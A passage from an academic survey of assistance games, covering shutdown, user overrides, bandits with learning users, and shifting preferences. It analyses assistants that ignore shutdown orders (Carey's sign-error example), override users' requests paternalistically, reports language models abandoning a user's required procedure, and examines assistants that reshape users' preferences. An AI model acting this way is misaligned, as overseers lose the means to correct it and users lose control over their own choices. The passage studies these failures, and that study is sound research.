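Russell replied that the AI in the example must be certain of something false, which could happen only if its prior gave the truth zero probability. An AI with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe is also an action that humans might object to, for instance if the AI is blocking the train tracks, and the off-switch argument then applies to observing too. Russell added that even if the prior left out the true utility function, it might include one so close that people would receive 99.9% of the possible benefit,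 probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky answered that every rule anyone knows how to write for inferring human values would settle on something far from the truth, and that acting on that result would destroy everything people value. If someone found a perfect rule, the AI would do what people want but still not let them edit the rule. The post concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

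Yudkowsky is right on the narrower point, and Milli and colleagues had already proved something close to it. In their model, obedience falls until the assistant follows only the orders that are correct. They count the extra reward as an advantage, while Yudkowsky considers the lost obedience a danger. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the debate as being over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. When the assistant stops deferring, someone who wants good outcomes loses nothing if its model is right, but she loses her means of correcting it if the model is wrong.

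### Errors the assistant cannot see

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an ordinary programming error can produce such a model. In the main example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action always yields 1, while a risky action yields 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error and the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is above 1 for either θ, so the faulty assistant takes the risky action no matter what the human orders or how much it learns about θ. In 5% of games the assistant is faulty and θ is 1. These games alone lower the average reward by 2.5, and no human policy can bring the average above zero.

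An order to shut down doesn't help if the assistant evaluates it like any other order, because the faulty assistant sees no reason to comply. Carey therefore tries several designs:

| Design | Best average reward the human can get |
|---|---|
| The assistant evaluates the shutdown order | Below 0 |
| The designer hard-codes compliance | 0.9 |
| Compliance is hard-coded, but the assistant can avoid states where the order is possible | Below 0 |
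| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| As above, with compensation for the reward lost by shutting down, and a small cost to avoidance | 0.9 |
| As above, with the same compensation, and a small gain from avoidance | Below 0 |

The large reward fails because it leads the assistant to shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensation works only if the assistant gains nothing by bypassing the button, but it might gain a little by using the button's hardware for something else.

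Milli and colleagues' test for missing features doesn't catch every error either. Carey imagines an assistant that mistakenly records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human orders the good action every time and the assistant predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test. It then performs the bad action forever, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down again.

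This is consistent with the theorems, which assume that the assistant has the correct posterior. But a shutdown button is meant for when other assumptions have failed, and Carey argues that it should not depend on an error-free prior and reward function. Carey calls for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the assistant has no incentive to remove, and thinks it feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that the assistant may also stop deferring when the game lasts more than one round, when the human is not rational, or when her feedback has a cost. But it suggests that the resulting behavior might still avoid the most catastrophic outcomes.

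Thorstad (2026) gives a more skeptical reply in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that a request to shut down is a credible warning that something terrible may happen if the AI continues, and that an AI that cares about people should treat it as one. Anyone who expects the AI to refuse must assume that it is badly confused about human preferences, or indifferent to them, even after people have stated them emphatically. Thorstad finds that assumption undefended. Carey's sign error shows that one small mistake is enough to cause this kind of confusion, but not how often such a mistake would survive in a system that had otherwise learned what people care about.

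### When overriding becomes paternalism

A person might object to an assistant that overrides her even if its model is correct. Suppose she wants to attend her sister's wedding but asks for trip B because she has misread the dates. An assistant that books trip A instead corrects her mistake about how to achieve her goal. But suppose she has read the dates correctly and would rather go climbing. If the assistant books A because most people in her position are glad they went to the wedding, it replaces her goal with a different one.

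John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, they should warn him and let him decide.

In Milli and colleagues' model, a justified override corrects only the human's choice of means, because θ represents her own ends. But the assistant acts on an estimate of θ. At p = 0.6, 46 people out of 100 ask for B. Of these, 28 prefer A, and the override gives them what they want. The other 18 prefer B. Another 12 people prefer B but ask for A by mistake, so all 30 people who prefer B get A. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7 because the assistant treats everyone as a typical person. Whether it could ever tell an error from an unusual preference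 is a separate inference problem.

An assistant should not always correct a user's mistakes about means, either. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) discusses "algorithmic paternalism", in which a system abandons the procedure a user has chosen because it calculates that another is more efficient. A user who asks an assistant to read each document itself may care about how it does the work, even if delegating the task would produce the same summary. In one experiment, two of three language models went from never following the required procedure to always following it once the researchers removed the tools for delegating. The overrides depended on which tools the models had, and they are hard to see as judgments about the user's good.

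The autonomy objection goes further and holds that a person may be entitled to make a choice even when it is a mistake. One reason is that she bears the consequences. *SIGMA* (2026) gives this reason in a written principle that tells a model to explain the risks and then respect the user's choice. Another reason is that people disagree about what is good for a person, and it is unclear who should decide. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define human flourishing, and leaves open when an AI may resist a person's stated preferences to promote it. A right to err is much less plausible for the child in the car, who does not understand the choice, or when the mistake would injure someone else.

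### Refusals that a user can overrule

An assistant can also refuse an order without substituting its own choice for the human's. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses and that the user should often have the last word. She should be able to insist on a task that would endanger only herself, but not one that would endanger people nearby, because they have not accepted the risk. To overrule a refusal, she would have to show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result.

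On this view, a robot that refuses to bring a beer to an alcoholic should explain why, then fetch the beer if the owner insists. The proposal is less convincing about ethical refusals, which users could also overrule. The paper's examples include an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. Like the people standing near a dangerous robot, the recipients of those emails have not accepted the risk.

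*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) takes a similar position on a user's request for advice about vapes. It proposes that an assistant should have a fiduciary duty to act in the user's best interests, but should act as an adviser and leave the decision to her. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) sets out five steps for deciding whether to override a command, including a mediation step that weighs the person's autonomy against safety and ethics.

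The case for overriding an order is strongest when the assistant has seen something the human hasn't. A robot guide dog should not cross on command if a car is running the red light, and its blind owner would agree if she knew about the car. Hornig (2026) models situations like this in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, where a human leads and an assistant with different information follows. Hornig finds that refusing can become a "safety trap", in which the assistant avoids harm indefinitely and the human never reaches her goal.

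The assistance game itself gives the assistant a reason to warn her before overriding her request. At p = 0.6, a request for B leaves the probability of B at 39%. Suppose the assistant then points out the dates, and she is right 90% of the time once she knows them. If she still asks for B, the probability rises to 85% and the assistant complies. Unless asking again is too burdensome, this is better than overriding her at once. But the assistant complies because her second request is good evidence, and if its prior had favored A strongly enough, it would have booked A anyway.

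### Whether the value of choosing fits inside θ

A defender of assistance games can reply that wanting to make one's own decisions is another preference, and that it belongs in θ with the rest. Milli and colleagues' model cannot represent this preference, because the reward depends on the state and the assistant's action but not on the human's order. Booking A at her request therefore earns the same reward as booking A against her wishes. If she cares about the difference, the assistant's model lacks a feature that matters to her, and in the simulations missing features made the assistant less obedient than it should have been.

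The repair is to count her latest order as part of the state. Thorstad makes a similar suggestion about shutdown, using the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but prefers to drop it once its owner has asked. An AI that respects human preferences could likewise rank a history in which it complies with a request above one in which it resists the request.

Suppose the human gains k whenever the assistant books the trip she asked for. At p = 0.6, complying with a request for B is worth 0.39 + k, and overriding it is worth 0.61, so the assistant complies if k is above about 0.22. With k = 0.25, it follows a request for B from anyone who is right more than 58% of the time, compared with 70% when k = 0.

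θ can therefore include a value for making her own choices, but that value protects her least when the stakes are highest. If the right trip were worth 100 instead of 1, a k of 0.25 would make almost no difference. The assistant would let her choose her own lunch but overrule her about her career. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, which would rule out any finite k. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives shutdown commands lexical priority. Giving her orders the same priority would solve this problem, but extending it to every order would bring back blind obedience and let the child take over the car.

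The assistant also has to learn how large k is, and it can't do so from her orders. k adds the same amount to every trip she could ask for, so a noisily rational human chooses between them exactly as she would without it. Her reaction to an override might show how much she minds, but the assistant would have to override her to see it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes a related difficulty with shutdown, which is that a preference for whatever the human has just asked for is easy to state but hard to learn from data about her preferences. She may also misjudge k herself, since people who insist on deciding are sometimes relieved when someone else does.

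A right to choose differs from a preference for choosing, because a person can keep the right after she has stopped caring about it. *When Autonomy Breaks* recalls the argument that there was no reason to free a happy slave. If autonomy mattered only as a term in θ, that argument would be hard to answer, and an assistant that overrode someone until she no longer minded would do her no further wrong by continuing. To protect the right, the designer would have to limit what the assistant may do from outside the game, whatever θ turns out to be.

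## Proofs and simulations with a human who is still learning

In the obedience models, the human sometimes orders the wrong trip but knows which one she prefers. A traveler who has been to neither place does not know this yet. One of the trips would please her more on average, so a fixed θ exists, but she can learn it only by going. Because θ is fixed, the game remains well defined, but its solutions and guarantees change considerably.

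### When neither player knows θ

In the standard game, with a prior of 0.7 on trip A, an informed traveler's request for B raised the probability that she prefers B from 0.3 to 1. A traveler with no experience of either place is equally likely to ask for B whichever trip she would turn out to prefer, so by Bayes' rule the probability stays at 0.3. Her requests become evidence only after she has tried something, and even then they show only how those trials went.

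The assistant now has to infer both θ and what the human has learned about θ so far. Chan and colleagues therefore put both into the hidden state of a POMDP in which the assistant sees only the human's choices. The part of the state that describes what she has learned can be large. Suppose she has eaten 50 meals, divided as evenly as possible among four restaurants, and each meal was either good or bad. An assistant that saw where she ate, but not whether she enjoyed it, would face more than 33,000 possible combinations of good-meal counts for each candidate θ.

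Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the standard game to a small POMDP only because they assumed the human knows θ, and the faster method of Malik and colleagues needs the same assumption. The human's part of the algorithm by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues takes the list of all past θs as input, so someone who never observes θ could not run it.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) indicates how hard the general problem is. In its games, either player can receive private information at many different times. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The human in these games still knows θ, and the result is about the worst case, so particular games with a learning human may be much easier. Chan and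 colleagues proved their results for one of the simplest games with a learning human.

### The assistive bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem named after slot machines. In each round, a player pulls one of N options, called arms, and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution, which she does not know. Trying an unfamiliar arm may yield less reward now and reveal something useful for later, so she has to balance exploring against exploiting what she knows. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a) the average reward of the arm pulled in a given round, the regret after T rounds is the sum of μ* − μ(a) over those rounds.

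The model fits many ordinary cases in which people find out what they like. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Romanian food. People may not know how they feel about it until they visit a restaurant, and even then they may have gone on an unusually good or bad night.

Chan and colleagues add an assistant that stands between the human and the arms:

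1. At the start, chance draws a θ that fixes the reward distribution of every arm. Neither player sees it.
2. The human requests an arm, based on which arms have been pulled so far and what they paid.
3. The assistant sees her request and pulls either that arm or a different one.
4. The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and receives the reward. The assistant does not see the reward.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The human follows a fixed learning strategy that the designer is assumed to know, so the problem is to find the best assistant for that strategy.

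Chan and colleagues first consider an informed human who makes random mistakes. In every round, she requests the best arm with probability f* and each inferior arm i with some smaller probability fᵢ. The assistant simply pulls whichever arm she has requested most often. Its expected regret, however long the game lasts, is at most the sum over the inferior arms of

(μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)².

If the averages of two arms differ by 0.3 and she requests the better one 80% of the time, the limit is 1.5. If she requests it only 60% of the time, the limit rises to about 15, but the loss is still a one-time loss.

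If the human is still learning θ, no assistant can keep expected regret finite for every θ, even if someone could program both players. For some values of θ, even a player who sees every reward has expected regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The assistant sees only requests, so it can't know more about θ than such a player would. Regret that would stay finite if the human knew θ therefore keeps growing, though slowly, when the human has to learn it.

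A weaker goal is consistency, which requires the average regret per round to fall to zero in the long run. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can achieve this whenever the human is noisily greedy, meaning that she requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. She need not explore, because the assistant can do so for her by setting aside certain rounds for each arm and pulling that arm whatever she requests. These rounds continue forever but become rarer, so their share of the total shrinks to zero. In all other rounds, the assistant pulls the arm she has requested most often. Her averages approach the true ones, so the best arm eventually becomes her most frequent request.

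### How a bad option gets locked in

The exploration rounds are essential. Suppose a familiar option is worth 0.5 per round, and an untried one yields 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The human is greedy and always asks for the option with the higher average so far. She tries the new option first and gets 0, which happens 20% of the time. Its average is now 0, so she asks for the familiar option.

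The assistant wrongly models her as an informed person who makes occasional mistakes, so it gives her what she has requested most often and breaks ties in favor of her latest request. She gets the familiar option, and the new option's average stays at 0 because she never gets it again. She asks for the familiar option in every later round and loses 0.3 each time, so a single bad trial leads to a total loss of about 300 after 1,000 rounds.

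The assistant meanwhile grows more confident that the familiar option is better. If it assumes that she names the better option 80% of the time, each request for the familiar one multiplies the odds in its favor by 4. Once these requests outnumber the others by ten, the odds are about a million to one. But her second request already showed that the trial failed, and the later ones add no information. An assistant that understood this, and that started with a uniform prior over the new option's value between 0 and 1, would still give the new option a 25% chance of being better. It would have reason to try it a few more times if many rounds remained. If the next two trials succeeded, which has a 64% chance, her average for the new option would rise to two thirds and she would start asking for it.

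Chan and colleagues prove the general result for a bandit with one known and one unknown arm. In some cases, there is a positive probability that a greedy learner and an assistant that pulls the arm she requests most often both settle on the worse arm and never leave it. A learner's mistakes reinforce themselves instead of cancelling out over many rounds as random mistakes do, because her choices determine what she learns.

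The greedy learner could have got stuck even without the assistant. The assistant can do more damage to someone who experiments. If she asks for the new option again in one round out of ten, she will discover its value on her own. But an assistant that mistakes these requests for errors will keep giving her the familiar option instead, so she will get no more chances to try the new one.

In the obedience models, the assistant overrides her requests because it has worked out what she wants. An assistant that schedules experiments for her also overrides them, but in an exploration round it has no better idea than she does of what she wants, and it pulls the arm so that she can find out. In both cases, the reward leaves out any value she places on choosing for herself.

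*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in recommender systems and solves it without overriding the user's choices. The system offers two items per round, and the user picks the one that looks better on her current estimate of θ. She learns from what she consumes, and her estimate for an item becomes reliable only once she has consumed similar ones. If she wrongly rejects an excellent item, she learns nothing about it and will reject it again. The system therefore works out whether she has enough experience for her next choice to be informative and, if she doesn't, offers her items of the kinds she has explored least.

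The system's regret then depends on how quickly she learns. Yao and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows as T^(1/2 + γ), apart from logarithmic factors and constants, where T is the number of rounds and γ, between 0 and 1/2, is larger for slower learners. Over 10,000 rounds, this factor is 100 when γ is close to 0 and 1,000 when γ is 0.25. As γ approaches 1/2, the factor approaches 10,000, so that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. At that point the user's estimate no longer converges on θ, so the system cannot learn θ either.

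### Requests as reports

A person who chooses badly can be easier to help than one who chooses well. A learner who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the last arm again if it gave a reward of 1, and for a different one at random if it gave 0. On her own, she never settles on one arm. With two arms that succeed 50% and 80% of the time, she spends two sevenths of her time on the worse one in the long run and loses about 0.086 per round on average. The greedy learner in the earlier example does slightly better by herself. A failed first trial or a later run of bad luck leaves her stuck on the familiar arm 25% of the time, so she loses 0.075 per round on average in the long run.

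With the right assistant, the order reverses. The win-stay-lose-shift learner asks for the arm just pulled if it gave a reward of 1, and for another if it gave 0. The assistant can therefore work out every reward from her requests and follow the best known bandit strategy, as if it had received the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then match the lowest regret that any single player could achieve. When the 0.8 option fails and she asks for the other one, the assistant records the failure but pulls the 0.8 option again if the rewards so far justify it.

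Her requests need not express a preference. Chan and colleagues mention a human who asks for one particular arm whenever the last reward was 0 and another whenever it was 1. An assistant that knows this code can help her just as well, whereas one that simply obeyed her would only ever pull those two arms, even if a third were better.

What limits the assistant is how much her requests reveal. Chan and colleagues measure this by mutual information, the number of bits that her actions carry about which arm is best. If the assistant is to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, her actions up to that point must carry at least

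(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits out of the 4 needed to name an arm. Her actions must carry at least as much information about her own experiences. No amount of computing power lets the assistant get around this limit, and better choices by the human don't help unless they also reveal more. It also applies to the assistant's own behavior, because her requests can tell it nothing about an arm that neither player has tried.

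### Simulated and real learners

Chan and colleagues tested these results in a bandit with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Always pulling the best arm would give a total reward of 40 on average. The assistant was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to help a simulated human who followed a particular strategy. They averaged the results over 100,000 simulated games.

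The assisted win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, while the best learner without help had a regret of 3.2. The unassisted learner used the Gittins index, which is optimal for a closely related problem. Chan and colleagues attribute the small gap to imperfect training. The table shows how much total reward changed when the assistant had the right model of the human, and when it treated her as an informed person who makes random mistakes.

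| Human's strategy | Change with the right model | Change when treated as informed |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy: best average so far 90% of the time, otherwise a random arm | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: a bonus for uncertain arms, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
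| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The ε-greedy learner lost about a tenth of the best possible reward when the assistant assumed she already knew what she liked, and she would have done better with no assistant. The assistant probably corrected the random choices that would have led her to better arms. In four of the five cases, treating a learner as informed was worse than leaving her alone.

Mistaking a learner for an informed human can also worsen the assistant's estimate of θ. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues let a program observe five choices and then measured the probability it gave to the true θ. When the program assumed that the human was informed, its estimate for three of the five learners was worse than if it had observed no choices.

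Knowing that the human is learning is not enough either. The ε-greedy learner gained only when the assistant had the right model of her, and lost between 0.11 and 2.20 when it mistook her for one of the other learners. But an assistant trained for the ε-greedy learner helped all the others except the one using the Gittins index, so some models of learning are safer to assume than others.

In another version of the game, the assistant decided in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human choose. It learned a three-stage routine. It first pulled the arms about equally often, so that the human could get to know them. Then it let her choose and observed her picks, and for the remaining rounds it pulled the arm she seemed to like best. An assistant trained for an informed human skipped the first stage, since that human had nothing to learn about the arms.

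All of this assumes that the designer knows the human's learning strategy, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true strategy of real people. Pandya and colleagues ran a related experiment in which 52 people played slot machines with six arms for 30 rounds. A program suggested which arm to pull, and the people made the final choice. Playing alone, people had an average regret of 23, the same as a standard algorithm called UCB. A modified version of UCB that explored less toward the end had a regret of 22 alone, but people paired with it had about 6 points less regret than people paired with ordinary UCB. People paired with a much cruder program, which had a regret of 36 alone, did about as well as those paired with ordinary UCB.

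People rarely gave up a choice because the program disagreed (about once in 30 rounds), but its suggestions affected what they chose later. Pandya and colleagues also found that players explored in two different styles and tended to do best with a program that explored as they did. The experiment supports the claim that being a good learner is different from being a good helper. But its rewards were points toward a bonus, so the players were learning about the machines and not about their own tastes.

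An assistant could also try to learn how a person learns. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) fits a model of human learning to recordings of people's actions, without assuming that people update their beliefs by any particular rule. The robot then includes the person's current understanding in the state it plans over, so it can choose actions that teach her. In simulations, the method handled people who were learning their goals and preferences as well as the robot's physics. In the study with real participants, a robot arm taught them to control it better. They were learning how heavy and sluggish the arm was, which the researchers could check against the facts in a way that isn't possible for a person's tastes.

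### What an observer can recover

An assistant that can't intervene may still be able to learn θ by watching. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much it could learn, which depends on what one assumes about the human learner.

The weaker assumption is that she has no regret in the long run, so that her average loss per round shrinks to zero. An observer can then find her best action simply by predicting that she most prefers whatever she did last. If her total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the total loss from acting on these predictions is at most f(T) + 1. The observer's loss is about the same as hers, even when she does badly. The greedy learner who got stuck on the familiar option does not satisfy the assumption, and an observer who copied her last action would lose the same 0.3 per round.

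The assistant may never be able to learn the rest of her preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who picks the first option every time. She has no regret whether that option is worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the options are equally good. Because she behaves identically in both cases, no method of inference can tell them apart. This matters when circumstances change. If her favorite trip sells out, for example, an assistant that has learned only her favorite can't determine what to book instead.

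The stronger assumption is that she converges to noisy rationality. Her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones, but she goes on choosing inferior options now and then, and chooses the worst ones least. In the long run, the difference in reward between options a and b is then

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(N(a)/N(b)),

where N counts how often she chose each option and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If β is 2 and she chose a three times as often as b, a is better by about 0.55. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks to zero as she learns, provided that she keeps choosing every option often enough. The observer also has to know β. If it were really 4, the same choices would imply a difference of only 0.27.

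Here the person's mistakes reveal her preferences, and if she stopped making them, she would reveal only her favorite option. A learner's early experiments can also reveal her preferences. In Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, an observer who knows the learner's method can recover the size of the differences between options, even though she eventually makes almost no mistakes. For example, she might try all the options in turn and drop one as soon as its average has fallen far enough behind. The required gap narrows as she gathers more data, so the observer can infer how much worse an option is from when she drops it. In a game of 1,000 rounds with two options, dropping one after 100 tries of each implies a difference of about 0.74, and dropping it after 400 tries of each implies about 0.37.

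This is consistent with the impossibility result, which covers observers who know only that the learner has no regret. Guo and colleagues also describe a learner whose choices reveal little even to someone who knows her method. She tries options at random for a fixed period, then commits to the one with the best average. Since the length of the trial period doesn't depend on the rewards, her choices show which option had the best average, but not by how much. They also prove that for any method, the error in estimating an option's reward cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tried it. An efficient learner soon abandons poor options, so her choices give little evidence about them.

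Neither of these papers lets the observer influence what the learner tries, which the assistant can do in Chan and colleagues' bandit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how much such influence would add. They also assume that an option gives the same reward each time, and leave random rewards for later work. In their model, one meal would reveal a restaurant's value, so the bad first trial that locked in the familiar option could not have misled anyone.

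### What experience has to report

In all of these results, θ stays fixed and the human's experience gives unbiased evidence about it. A single reward may mislead her, but the average reward from an option approaches its true value as she tries it more often. The proof that an assistant can help a greedy learner depends on this, because the exploration rounds work by bringing her averages closer to the true values. Her reward from a tenth dinner at a restaurant must therefore come from the same distribution as her reward from the first. If she grows tired of the place, or acquires a taste for it because the assistant keeps taking her there, that distribution changes and her average mixes old values with new ones.

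She also has to register her rewards correctly. Someone who remembers a miserable trip as an adventure will ask to go again, and an assistant that sees only her requests will record a success. More trips will not correct the error if she misremembers them all the same way. The proofs also assume that people's tastes settle with experience, which experiments would have to test.

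## Proofs about preferences that change

When a traveler is still finding out whether she prefers place A or place B, her assistant has a definite target, which is what she would want if she had been to both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this target for people who lack experience or hold false beliefs, but argues that it fails when informed preferences change. Suppose the traveler knows both places well and prefers A in March, but then takes up climbing and prefers B by May. More information would not reconcile the two preferences. An assistant that books a June trip in March has to decide which preference to serve, and it may have helped cause the change.

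### A reward function that can move

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with the DR-MDP. Like the assistance game, it has states, reward parameters θ and rewards, but θ can change. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, so the assistant's action a helps determine both. The person is not a player in the model and appears only as the current θ. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows every reward function and how each action shifts the person between them, so the failures in their examples don't come from uncertainty about what the person wants.

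A policy is optimal with respect to a given θ if it maximizes expected total reward when every step is scored by that θ, even steps at which the person has a different θ. A problem is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could come to have. Ambiguity therefore depends partly on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can change people in more ways can give them more reward functions, so a single policy is less likely to be optimal for all of them.

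In the main example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His rewards per step are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original θ | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's θ after exposure | −100 | +100 |

The best policy under his original θ is never to show him the material, even if he has come to want it, while the best policy under his later θ is always to show it. No policy is best under both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

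### Why adding θ to the state does not help

One might object that Bob's outlook could be included in the state, just as the weather can be. A person who wants soup in winter and salad in summer has one reward function that takes the weather into account.

The designer would still have to choose a number for the step in which the assistant converts Bob. Original Bob assigns it −100 and exposed Bob assigns it +100. The obvious choice is to use whichever θ he has at the time, but this assumes that his evaluation at that time is the one that counts, which Carroll and colleagues dispute. Without that assumption, the larger state doesn't settle whose evaluation counts.

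They also prove that an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward can represent any rule U for scoring whole histories. In their construction, the state contains the entire history, and the reward is zero until the end, when it equals the history's score under U. A static objective is therefore always available, but someone must first choose U.

Choosing U would not fully restore the assistance game either. In the game, the human acts to maximize the shared reward, but Bob acts on his current θ. After exposure, he will ask for more conspiracy theories even if they are harmful under U.

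### Maximizing reward as it is felt

Real-time reward scores each step by the θ the person has at that step. Over n steps, always showing Bob the material yields −100 once and +100 each time after, for a total of 100n − 200, while doing nothing yields 10n. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting Bob scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

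This undermines the off-switch argument even though Bob makes no error. Suppose the assistant announces a ten-step plan to convert him and waits for his answer. Bob knows his present preferences perfectly and says no. Under real-time reward, the plan scores 800 and obeying him scores 100, so the assistant has a reason not to ask. In the original game, waiting for an informed human was safe because her veto and the assistant's objective reflected the same θ. Here the objective also includes rewards that Bob would assign only after becoming someone he does not want to be.

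A defender of real-time reward could say that the numbers are wrong. If conversion is terrible for Bob, he should give it a penalty greater than 100, and over ten steps any penalty above 800 would prevent it. Carroll and colleagues reply that exposed Bob could then raise his own numbers to make conversion worthwhile again, and original Bob could respond in turn, without end. Adding the rewards makes sense only if both outlooks share a scale, and whether they do is disputed.

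Maximizing real-time reward can even favor influence that a person would reject under both her original and her altered preferences. In another example, a person's original θ gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while her altered θ gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Over ten steps, never influencing her yields 50. Influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the last yields 185, because the influence keeps her at the altered θ, which gives both actions higher rewards. One could argue that she is better off that way. Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should respect her autonomy, since she would reject the influence under either θ.

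### Serving the preferences a person started with

An assistant that judges everything by the person's initial θ can still have a reason to change it, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy, and he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he comes to dislike it, and his reward by his new θ is −10 per step.

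A poet's life still counts as a success under Derek's initial θ, so the assistant keeps encouraging him. After 100 steps, his total reward is −1,000 under the preferences he actually has. Living the life he wanted changes what he wants, so the assistant has moved him away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues show that a suitable choice of rewards can make the loss in such cases arbitrarily large.

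The initial θ can also trap a person. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant meets him, it will keep him that way, and if he recovers, it will expose him again. Periodically asking for his preferences may not help, because he may ask to stay as he is. Kanwal and Tran note that inverse reinforcement learning, which gave the assistance game its older name, favors early preferences in this way because it infers preferences from demonstrations.

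### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the reward that θ assigns to step t, θ₀ is the person's initial reward parameter, and θₙ is her parameter after the last of n steps. Inaction is the policy of always doing nothing.

| Objective | What the assistant maximizes | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
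| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θₙ) | People judge best in retrospect | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Ignoring later preferences should remove the motive to change them | It can trap Bob and make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × rₜ(θ), summed over t and θ | People change without AI, and the assistant should follow that course | It gives up on improving that course and still pushes Derek into poetry |
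| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would be under inaction | With influence ruled out, real-time reward looks safe | It forbids good influence too, and may leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the present step only | An assistant that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Some influence pays immediately, and the assistant is less capable |
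| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ*) for one chosen θ* | One set of preferences is the right one | Someone must choose θ*, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: a policy at least as good as inaction by every θ, which no other such policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another | The assistant should not leave any version of the person worse off | Often only inaction qualifies |

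"UD" stands for unambiguously desirable. One candidate for θ* is what the person would want after ideal reflection.

Two further cases help to compare the objectives. In one, a recommender can serve clickbait, which pleases a reader briefly but leaves him disillusioned and harder to please. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, but once energized she wants the trainer to do it even at times when she is tired. Starting from each person's original state, the objectives recommend the following:

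| Objective | Convert Bob? | Push Derek into poetry? | Serve clickbait? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes, if n is above 2 | No | Only at the last step | Yes, if n is above 2 |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No | Yes |
| Initial reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No | No |
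| Myopic reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privileged reward | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No | No |

The columns for Bob and Diana match because the two problems are mathematically identical, with exercise taking the place of conspiracy theories in Diana's case. Yet many people who would stop the assistant from converting Bob would be glad to see it nudge Diana toward exercise. No objective that uses only the rewards and transitions can treat the two cases differently.

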